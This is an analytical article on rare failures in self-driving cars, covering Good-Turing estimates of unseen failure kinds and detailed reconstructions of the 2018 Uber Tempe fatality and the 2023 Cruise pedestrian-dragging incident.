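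In ordinary software, most of the faults can cause only a small share of the failures. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A single bug that caused a failure every five years would cause as many failures as 1,000 of these rare bugs combined. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test that finds many obscure bugs may improve safety less than one that finds a few common ones.

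Repairs could increase the share of severe harm that comes from rare faults. When a common fault injures people, engineers notice it and fix it early, so the dangerous faults that remain tend to be ones nobody has seen. Yet companies also tolerate common faults that look harmless, such as braking slightly late, and these can injure someone when there is less room. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

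### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate how much of a distribution they have not yet seen. In *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, Sampson describes a person who logs the first thousand birds in a garden and counts 30 species. Nightingales may visit occasionally without appearing in the log, so the next bird could belong to a new species. According to I. J. Good, whose account *STADS* (2018) repeats, Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the chance of this while breaking Enigma codes. Good published the method in 1953.

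Applied to failures, the estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of failures seen and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an intuitive reason for it. Take one failure out of the record and ask whether its kind would have been new to the rest. The answer is yes only if that kind appears once. Doing this for every failure in turn gives *f*₁ yeses out of *n*.

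Before any repairs, the formula gives the expected answers for Koopman's fleets. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. With 100 kinds, it is practically zero. An operator can use the formula without knowing in advance which fleet it has, but it has to decide what counts as a kind. The counts below are invented, and all three rows describe the same 200 failures.

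| How engineers sort the failures | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object, manoeuvre and weather | 95 | 60 | 30% |
| By the repair that would have prevented them | 30 | 12 | 6% |
| By stage: perception, prediction or planning | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Merging kinds of failure can never raise the estimate, because a merged kind that appears only once must have appeared only once before the merger. Splitting kinds far enough makes every failure unique and raises the estimate to 100%. The problem of description therefore affects the estimate too, and sorting failures by repair is again the most useful choice.

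Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in real data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's tilt to get 44 states, and then by the intensity of movement to get 78. The estimated share of use that fell in states with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

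The estimate also needs a reasonable number of failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n*, where *n* is the number of failures. With 200 failures, the typical error is at most about 6 percentage points. Severe crashes are the failures people most want to forecast, but there are few of them. With only ten, the typical error could be 25 points, which would make the estimate almost useless.

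Hsu's version assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't change. A fleet breaks this assumption because copies of the same software have identical defects, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. If a power cut gave 50 cars the same failure in one evening, the 200 failures in the finest sorting would become 250 and the estimate would drop from 30% to 24%, even though the operator would have learned almost nothing about the rest of the tail.

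Repairs distort the estimate in the other direction. If engineers perfectly repaired each kind of failure as soon as it appeared, every kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. The next failure would be new, but only because the old ones could no longer happen. Even the fleet with 100 kinds of failure would produce only new ones until it ran out. A record in which every severe crash looks new is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail unless we also know how quickly the company makes repairs.

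### How much one repair covers

If each repair in Koopman's 100,000-kind fleet prevented 1,000 kinds of surprise instead of one, the kinds would fall into 100 groups, each arising once every 100 million miles, and the fleet would behave exactly like the 100-kind fleet. The difference between the two examples can therefore come entirely from how many kinds of surprise each repair prevents.

Zhao and colleagues build this into their model of testing. They define a "failure region" as a set of failure-causing situations that a single repair eliminates. A region may lie within one type of scene or spread across many, and they give a perception error as an example of the second kind. Koopman's slides include two misses by the software, one of a person beside a light pole and one in front of a dark vehicle. These may be unrelated failures, or they may both come from a weakness in separating objects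 from their background, which would also cause failures in many other scenes.

Koopman's examples of local knowledge raise the same question. They include families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students running across a busy road from a bus to reach a class, Halloween, and the first day of school. These triggers are all different, but each puts people on foot in unusual numbers or places, and a car that slowed down around pedestrians would probably cope with many of them. The triggers could therefore have a heavy tail even if only a few mechanisms cause the failures. The kangaroos that confused the test car in Australia were also a new trigger for an old mechanism.

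There are two good replies to this. One is that Zhao and colleagues' simple model assumes a repair works completely and creates no new failures. Retraining a network may fix a failure only partly and may create new ones, and Koopman suspects that end-to-end systems are especially hard to correct once they have learned a bad behavior. The other is that broad repairs can make a car too cautious. A car that slowed for every ambiguous shape would stop needlessly all day, so engineers narrow their repairs to keep the service usable, which leaves more of the tail untouched.

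Learned software may also handle many surprises that didn't come up in development. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) accepts that driving conditions may have a heavy tail but notes that a rare case isn't necessarily a difficult one. A purple van, for example, may cause no trouble even if the training data contains none. Koopman counts only unsafe surprises in his example, so harmless rarities don't refute his arithmetic, but they do undermine any attempt to support it by listing strange things people have seen on the road.

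Recent tests suggest that this ability to generalise is incomplete. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared paths chosen by three learned planners, Poutine, RAP and VMA, with expert driving in unusual scenes. The planners often created threats that the expert's driving did not, and averaged scores often hid them. The researchers sorted these threats into only 32 types, which shows that unusual scenes can produce recognisable kinds of bad driving. They say the list isn't exhaustive, and each type describes what went wrong on the road rather than its cause, so the low number doesn't prove that there are few mechanisms.

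### Whether the tail can be cut off

The tail might end. If every kind of unsafe surprise occurred at least once in 100 million miles on average, a billion miles of testing would find nearly all of them. A shorter test couldn't confirm this, because it could miss the rarest kinds. New roads, roadworks and vehicles also keep changing what a car meets, so new kinds of surprise may appear as engineers fix the old ones.

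A company doesn't have to reach the end of the tail, though. Koopman asks whether it can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and he thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Russell Ong of iMerit, a firm that labels data on edge cases, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a bar of 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. If these are shares of situations handled correctly, the higher bar allows about one thirty-third as many failures. Cutting the failure rate by that factor would take about 350 million miles of driving and repair in Koopman's 100-kind fleet and about 350 billion in the 100,000-kind fleet.

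Operators can also avoid parts of the tail without understanding them. A narrower operational design domain keeps cars away from snow or fast roads, and lower speeds limit the harm from whatever still goes wrong. Simulation is of limited help because, as *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) warns, engineers still have to work out which scenes to put in even an accurate simulator. *STADS* uses the Good-Turing estimate to put an upper bound on the chance that fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, has left an error undiscovered. That bound covers only errors that the generated inputs could reach, and a driving simulator has the same limitation.

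Remote assistance is a more promising way to deal with surprises that nobody predicted, because the assistant needn't have seen the situation before. Koopman regards it as essential for today's robotaxis. But the car must first recognise that it needs help, and machine-learned software tends to be overconfident in just these situations. The assistant may then need tens of seconds or more to understand the scene. That delay is acceptable at a closed road or a flooded street where the car can wait. But if a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, the car will have stopped or hit her before anyone can answer. Remote assistance may therefore resolve many slow surprises and leave the fast ones, which are more likely to kill.

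### Attempts to measure the tail

No public data show how heavy the tail of driving failures is. Measuring it would require a large record of failures, sorted by mechanism or repair, with severity, mileage and software version for each. Operators may have such records. The federal crash reports omit the mileage and usually omit the mechanism.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to define the long tail. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) found no definition of the long-tail problem and no analysis of its properties. It attributed the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the huge number of variables that describe a driving scene. *SAIL* (2026) still found no consistent definition of a long-tail trajectory. It ranked vehicle movements by prediction error, by closeness to a collision and by the vehicle's state. The top 5% on each measure corresponded to different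 situations, so the movements that are hardest to predict are not simply the most dangerous ones.

Most attempts at measurement have counted kinds of traffic scene instead of kinds of failure. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from drone recordings of German highways into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added a hypothetical category that made up one scene in 1,000, and calculated how many scenes a dataset would need for 95% certainty that it contained every category. It would need 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their own training set of 9,841 scenes would therefore be large enough for 64 categories but far too small for 128 or 253.

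Roßberg and colleagues had no reliable way to choose between these sortings. The frequencies in their data also differ from those in real traffic, because they had balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common. A deeper limitation for the heavy-tail argument is that the method tests whether a dataset contains every category above a chosen frequency, whereas Koopman is concerned with the combined weight of everything below it.

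Earlier figures for coverage have similar problems. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) estimated that its dataset covered 81.52% of real driving, but it described each of 13,599 scenarios by only two numbers, a road user's speed on entering and on leaving. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that just two categories, motorway and non-motorway driving, can give full coverage.

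Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law with one or two adjustable numbers describes the variation in both human and automated driving, including its extremes. Under a power law, extreme behaviour is rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. The curve describes how cars behave and doesn't measure how many ways they fail. If anything, a single curve running from ordinary to extreme driving fits the magnification thesis better, though events on the same curve can still have different causes.

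Pal and colleagues come closest to measuring the quantity Koopman's argument requires, but outside driving. They estimated that about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples, both for wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning. That seems too strong, because they chose how finely to divide the states in each case, and finer divisions raise the figure. Their framework also multiplies the probability of each thinly covered state by a weight for the harm it could cause. Similar weights for driving would let researchers test directly whether rare kinds of situation account for most of the severe harm.

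An operator could learn something about its own tail without deciding how to categorize failures. It could track how fast its failure rate falls as engineers fix the problems they find. The rate should fall quickly if there are 100 kinds of failure and hardly at all if there are 100,000. This method works only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions. Popov argues that a single failure rate per mile ignores changes in road conditions and can make predictions too optimistic. If a fleet moved to easier roads during the repairs, its failure rate could fall for that reason alone, and it could appear to have a short tail.

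## Unstable object classification and the 2018 Tempe death

A company's logs might show whether similar but less serious failures preceded a severe crash, but outsiders rarely see them. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a partial exception because investigators obtained the software's record of the final seconds. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system still under development. The road was dry, the street lamps were on, and the system reported no sensor or component failures. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat.

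The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and could have stopped in less than half that distance. It slowed to 39 miles per hour because its route turned right at the next junction. It didn't brake for Herzberg because, for most of that time, its software predicted that she would stay out of its path.

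### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other. It gave most objects a typical goal and combined this with their past positions to predict a path. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was to keep to that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's past positions.

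| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
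| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently predicted that Herzberg would be outside the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to steer around her.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system couldn't classify anybody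 as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Some of the investigators' wording can be read that way, but the final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), concludes that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing. If Spectrum was right, everyone who crossed away from a crosswalk was at risk of the same failure, whereas on the NTSB's account the label also had to be wrong or unstable.

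### Why a crossing pedestrian looked stationary

Tracking software calculates speed from changes in position, so it can't detect movement from a single position. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the car's path at 1.4 metres per second. She has been in view for one second and is now 5.6 metres from the centre of the path, and the car will reach the point where she would cross in four seconds. Suppose also that the software changes her label once a second and discards her past positions each time.

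| Seconds until the car arrives | Her distance from the centre of the car's path | Predicted distance on arrival, past positions kept | Predicted distance on arrival, past positions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 m | 0 m | 5.6 m |
| 3 | 4.2 m | 0 m | 4.2 m |
| 2 | 2.8 m | 0 m | 2.8 m |
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0 m | 1.4 m |

With the pedestrian's past positions, the software predicts a collision from the start. Without them, it cannot calculate her speed and treats her as stationary. If the car is 2 metres wide, its path appears clear until she is within a metre of the centre of that path, 0.7 seconds before the car arrives. The software updates her position at every step, but each time it treats her as standing still, only closer to the centre.

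In Tempe, the loss of past positions explains the "stationary" predictions but not the predictions that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. The table of labels lists only changes, so the software must have kept labelling her a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At walking pace she would have moved about 1.5 metres sideways in that time, and the software could use those positions, but it kept predicting that she would follow the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles apparently outweighed the evidence that she was crossing the road. A wrong label was therefore dangerous even when it did not change, and keeping her past positions might not have saved her unless the software also gave them more weight.

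### Braking distance and the one-second suppression

Uber limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 45 miles per hour, or 20.1 metres per second, the stopping distance is

20.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

At the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point 2.6 seconds before impact and about 22 metres from it at 1.2 seconds. It could easily have stopped within 50 metres, but not within 22.

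This calculation assumes the brakes reach full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. That raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres, and the car could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. If a hazard required harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed, the software held back its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was there because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked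 as hard as the limits allowed if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed little. These estimates of how fast the car would have hit Herzberg start from its recorded speed of 43 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before the crash.

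| Response at 1.2 seconds | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Action suppression, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking, building up at Uber's limit | 35 mph |
| Immediate braking, building up at the faster limit Uber adopted after the crash | 23 mph |
| Immediate braking at the full 7 metres per second squared | 18 mph |

Most of the chance to save her had gone by then, because the wrong predictions had used up more than four seconds.

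Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk for the NTSB. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. The second safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributor. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and still avoid the crash.

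### Learned perception and hand-written rules

The wrong labels probably came from a learned classifier, but the steps that made them lethal look like rules that engineers wrote. The software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, expected a bicycle to follow its lane, gave pedestrians no crossing goal away from crosswalks, and waited a second before braking hard. If so, the crash was only partly a failure of machine learning. The classifier did not reliably identify a person walking beside a bicycle at night, and the rest of the software depended on reliable labels.

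After these details emerged, safety engineer Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University wrote on a mailing list that a decent hazard analysis would have flagged both the missing category of pedestrian and the loss of past positions. Driscoll (2019) replied in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, questioning why cars need to classify obstacles so finely. He suggested that two classes might be enough for now, one for things a car must not hit and one for things it may, such as blown snow or plastic bags.

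Discarding past positions can be reasonable, though. A label may change because the tracker has jumped to another object, and then the old positions belong to something else. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) found that speeds taken from a track were worse than speeds taken from neighbouring frames, because a track's speed includes any jump between objects. Such a false speed could make a car brake for a parked van. But Uber's rule treated every change of label as a change of object, and it replaced the lost speed with an assumption that was least safe for someone crossing the road.

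Uber rewrote these rules after the crash. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. Uber also removed action suppression and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber said the new version correctly labelled Herzberg at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It said the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

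The replay is the best available evidence that engineers could have repaired the fault, but Uber ran it itself. Its engineers had also had six months to study the crash, which makes the result less impressive. The replay also doesn't show which change mattered. The new software got the label right, so we don't know whether keeping past positions would have saved Herzberg if the label had kept changing. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

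### The fleet's earlier crashes and interventions

Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which its test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle struck the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary car. In the remaining two, the Uber car hit something. One car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane from a bicycle lane, and the other hit a parked car after its operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

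Someone who had studied all 37 crashes would have expected more rear-end collisions. None of the 37 involved a moving person whose path the software had misjudged. The bollard crash is the closest precedent, since the bollard was partly in the car's lane and the car failed to avoid it. But the NTSB's short description doesn't give a cause, and a bollard doesn't move, so losing its past positions would have done no harm. The mechanism of Herzberg's death was new relative to the crash record, which is good evidence for the novelty thesis if the record of minor events is limited to crashes.

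Uber's record of 37 incidents in 18 months may be incomplete. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who managed operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed senior staff to say that the company's cars were "routinely in accidents". According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. At that rate, the fleet would have reached 37 incidents in under three months. However, the NTSB counted only incidents during automated driving, while Miller blamed both the technology and the operators, so he may have included damage that happened under manual control. He described one car that drove along the pavement for several metres and another that forced a driver to swerve out of its way, and he complained that logs of such incidents went unreviewed for days or weeks.

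Uber had far more interventions than crashes. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes press reporting that the company was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Miller's email put the figure at one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, even one intervention every 13 miles would have meant about 43,000 on that route alone.

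Some of these probably involved people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them during automated driving. If an operator had braked because the car was not yielding to a pedestrian whose label kept changing, engineers would have had a reason to make the repair that Uber made after the crash. Under the sorting test, Herzberg's death would then count as a magnified failure relative to Uber's logs. It seems likely that such an intervention happened at least once in 50,000 trips, but nobody has published a case. There may not have been one if the software labelled most of these pedestrians consistently, or if they waited for the car to pass.

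The crash could also count as a new combination. It required a wrong or changing label, a person away from a crosswalk, no independent emergency braking and an inattentive operator. Uber knew that each of these could occur. It had disciplined 18 operators over phone use in the ten months to February 2018, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. But if changing labels had already caused trouble around pedestrians, the fault was worth repairing regardless of the other safeguards. The crash therefore seems more likely to be a magnified version of failures already in the logs, though this rests on an inference about what the logs contained.

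Action suppression complicates the idea that minor errors are useful warnings. Uber's engineers used it to deal with a frequent minor error, the false alarm, but it weakened the car's defences in a real emergency. *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, a post on a commentator's blog, relays an early press report that Uber executives similarly believed the company had gone too far in tuning the software to react less to possible false alarms. A company can learn the wrong lesson from minor errors because changes that reduce needless braking can also make the car more likely to fail to brake when it should.

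### Measuring how stable labels and tracks are

Research on other systems suggests that changing labels are an ordinary fault. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) used roadside sensors to follow 48 road users. The software gave 47 of them the right label for most of their time in view. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, who looked narrow enough to be a pedestrian. Even road users who ended up with the right label could be given several others first, as the software's estimate of their size grew. This resembles what happened in Tempe, although the roadside software had no rule to discard past positions and did not steer a car.

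Standard tests can miss the problem because they average over many objects. A common score, multiple object tracking accuracy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, is

1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / (true objects),

with everything counted frame by frame. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives an existing object a new identity, which costs it the old history much as Uber's rule did. Suppose that a test follows 100 people for 5.6 seconds at ten frames a second. Six identity switches lower the score by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if all six happen to one person who is stepping into the road. Newer scores give more weight to keeping identities, but they are still averages.

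*EPSM* (2025) gives an example of how far an average score can mislead. A car approaches a junction and fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The standard F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects most other things correctly. A score that accounts for the danger drops from 0.74 to 0.04. *EPSM* chose this scene to illustrate the problem and reports that the two kinds of score usually agree. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) argues that identity switches and short misses tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first. If so, averages will understate the risk where it is highest.

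Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed a direct measure of steadiness called the Stability Index. They take the box that a detector draws round an object in two consecutive frames, remove the object's real movement, and compare what is left:

index = confidence stability × (position stability + size stability + heading stability) / 3.

A perfectly steady detector scores 100. On Waymo's public driving data, 11 detectors scored between 80.5 and 84.9 for vehicles but between 62.0 and 74.7 for pedestrians. In one of the paper's illustrations, flickering boxes make the tracker calculate an abnormal speed. In another, shaky boxes make a stationary vehicle appear about to merge into traffic, which is the reverse of the error in Tempe.

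The results suggest that more accurate detectors also tend to be more stable, although the researchers say there is no evident correlation. Across the 11 detectors, the correlation is about 0.8 for vehicles and 0.9 for pedestrians. There are exceptions, such as TransFusion, which was the most accurate detector for vehicles but only seventh in stability. A company that improves accuracy will therefore probably get steadier detections too, but this isn't guaranteed. The stability index also leaves out the object's label, so a detector could switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" inside a perfectly steady box without lowering its score.

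Researchers have measured changing labels more directly in related problems. *WASABI* (2026) tracked the labels that software gave to lane boundaries and cut the rate of flicker by 30%. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that between 16% and 29% of pixels in drone footage changed label from one sampled frame to the next. Some of these changes came from the drone's own movement. In a separate calculation for one model, correcting for that movement reduced the figure from 30% to 26%. Neither result gives a rate for pedestrians seen from a car, but both show that a developer could routinely measure label changes.

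### Attempts to steady the software

Making labels harder to change would have stopped Herzberg's label from switching between "vehicle" and "other", but it might well not have made her safer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses this approach for traffic signs. Its software takes a majority vote over recent frames, locks the winning label once confidence is high enough, and changes it only after enough contrary evidence, ignoring "unknown" results in the meantime. Herzberg's label might well have locked on "vehicle", and the system would then have steadily predicted that she would continue along the left lane.

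Keeping track of an object that briefly disappears involves a similar compromise. In general video detection, *Albireo* (2026) notes that one missed frame can end an established track, which the software must then rebuild from scratch. Its method keeps the track for up to two missed checks. Allowing five or eight made the results worse, because boxes remained after the objects had gone. Tracking also cannot make up for a detector that fails for longer. *PaniCar* (2025) tested three trackers of a type that some driver-assistance systems use, and none compensated for detections lost in the glare of emergency-vehicle lights.

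Better training can make a detector more stable, but sometimes makes it less accurate. Wang and colleagues penalised a detector for making different errors about the same object at different moments. Stability and accuracy both improved for vehicles, but for pedestrians the stability score rose from 68.4 to 73.1 while accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8.

Another approach is to make prediction less dependent on labels and identities. *HiMAP* (2026) reports that nearly all forecasting methods still assume reliable tracking, although tracking often fails in crowded or partly hidden scenes. Its own method reconstructs past movement from detections that carry no identity, which addresses the fault in Uber's software more directly than a steadier label would. Occupancy networks are a modern counterpart to Driscoll's suggestion that cars should rely less on identifying obstacles. They predict which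 small blocks of space around the car are full, though many also label the contents. These predictions flicker too, and *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) proposes a measure of the flicker and a way to reduce it.

A car might also monitor its own perception and slow down when it has probably missed something. *TRIM* (2026) looks for signs of missed objects in the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames, which worked better than using a single frame. But when set to catch 95% of the cases with a missed object, its best version also raised a false alarm in about 76% of the cases where no object was missed. A car that slowed for every alarm would hardly be usable, and its engineers would face the same pressure to suppress alarms that Uber's engineers faced in 2018.

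## The misread collision in San Francisco in 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The software's worst error came after the impact, unlike the errors that led to the Tempe death.

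Most of what the public knows about the collision comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published together in a filing to California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The recorded speeds and times are still the best evidence available, and some of them reflect badly on the company.

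### From the green light to the second stop

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars moved off. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking.

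| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's forecasts put her and the Nissan on a possible collision course | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her | About 17.6 mph |
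| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for 36 seconds before it lost her, about a second after the Nissan hit her. After that, it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something it couldn't identify in the road ahead, and the first stop lasted a twentieth of a second.

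### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software chose among several responses to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

To locate the impact, the software looked up the last tracked positions of nearby objects. It relied on lidar for these positions, but at such short range the car's own body blocked most of the sensors' view of the woman. Exponent found that the lidar sensors could see only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact. If it had registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, but instead it tried to stop in the outermost lane.

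The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software concluded that it still had to move. The car didn't wait for remote assistance. Staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman. One of them later described hearing the bumps. A camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

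The car stopped after 20 feet because of another misreading. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), the woman's leg made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic check wrongly attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that false diagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

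Exponent named the false side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Cruise also played down the map error in its own summary. But on Exponent's account, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had got either the impact or the map right, so both errors seem to have been necessary. The false side impact was still the more dangerous fault, because on many roads it could have caused the dragging without any map error. The map error mattered here only because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. If it had hit the woman in an inner lane, software with a perfect map would still have tried to pull over with her underneath.

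Waiting for remote assistance would have guarded against both errors. Koopman argues that after a collision, the risk of moving justifies a brief wait, even if the car blocks traffic. A stationary car can also cause a crash, as the robotaxi that stopped on a San Francisco freeway did. But this street had a 25 mile-per-hour limit and the car needed to wait only a few seconds for a person to connect, so waiting would have been much less risky than moving.

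Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. It meant that nothing had broken, so the weaknesses were of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Cruise recalled 950 systems and updated the collision-detection software. It said the new version would have kept the car still, but published no test results to support this.

### Which parts were learned

Exponent describes Cruise's prediction software as an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model". The car kept accelerating while the woman was in its lane because this model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. She did leave the lane, and the prediction was wrong only in not allowing for her to come back. The published report redacts most of its description of perception, so outsiders can't tell how much of the system that lost track of her was learned.

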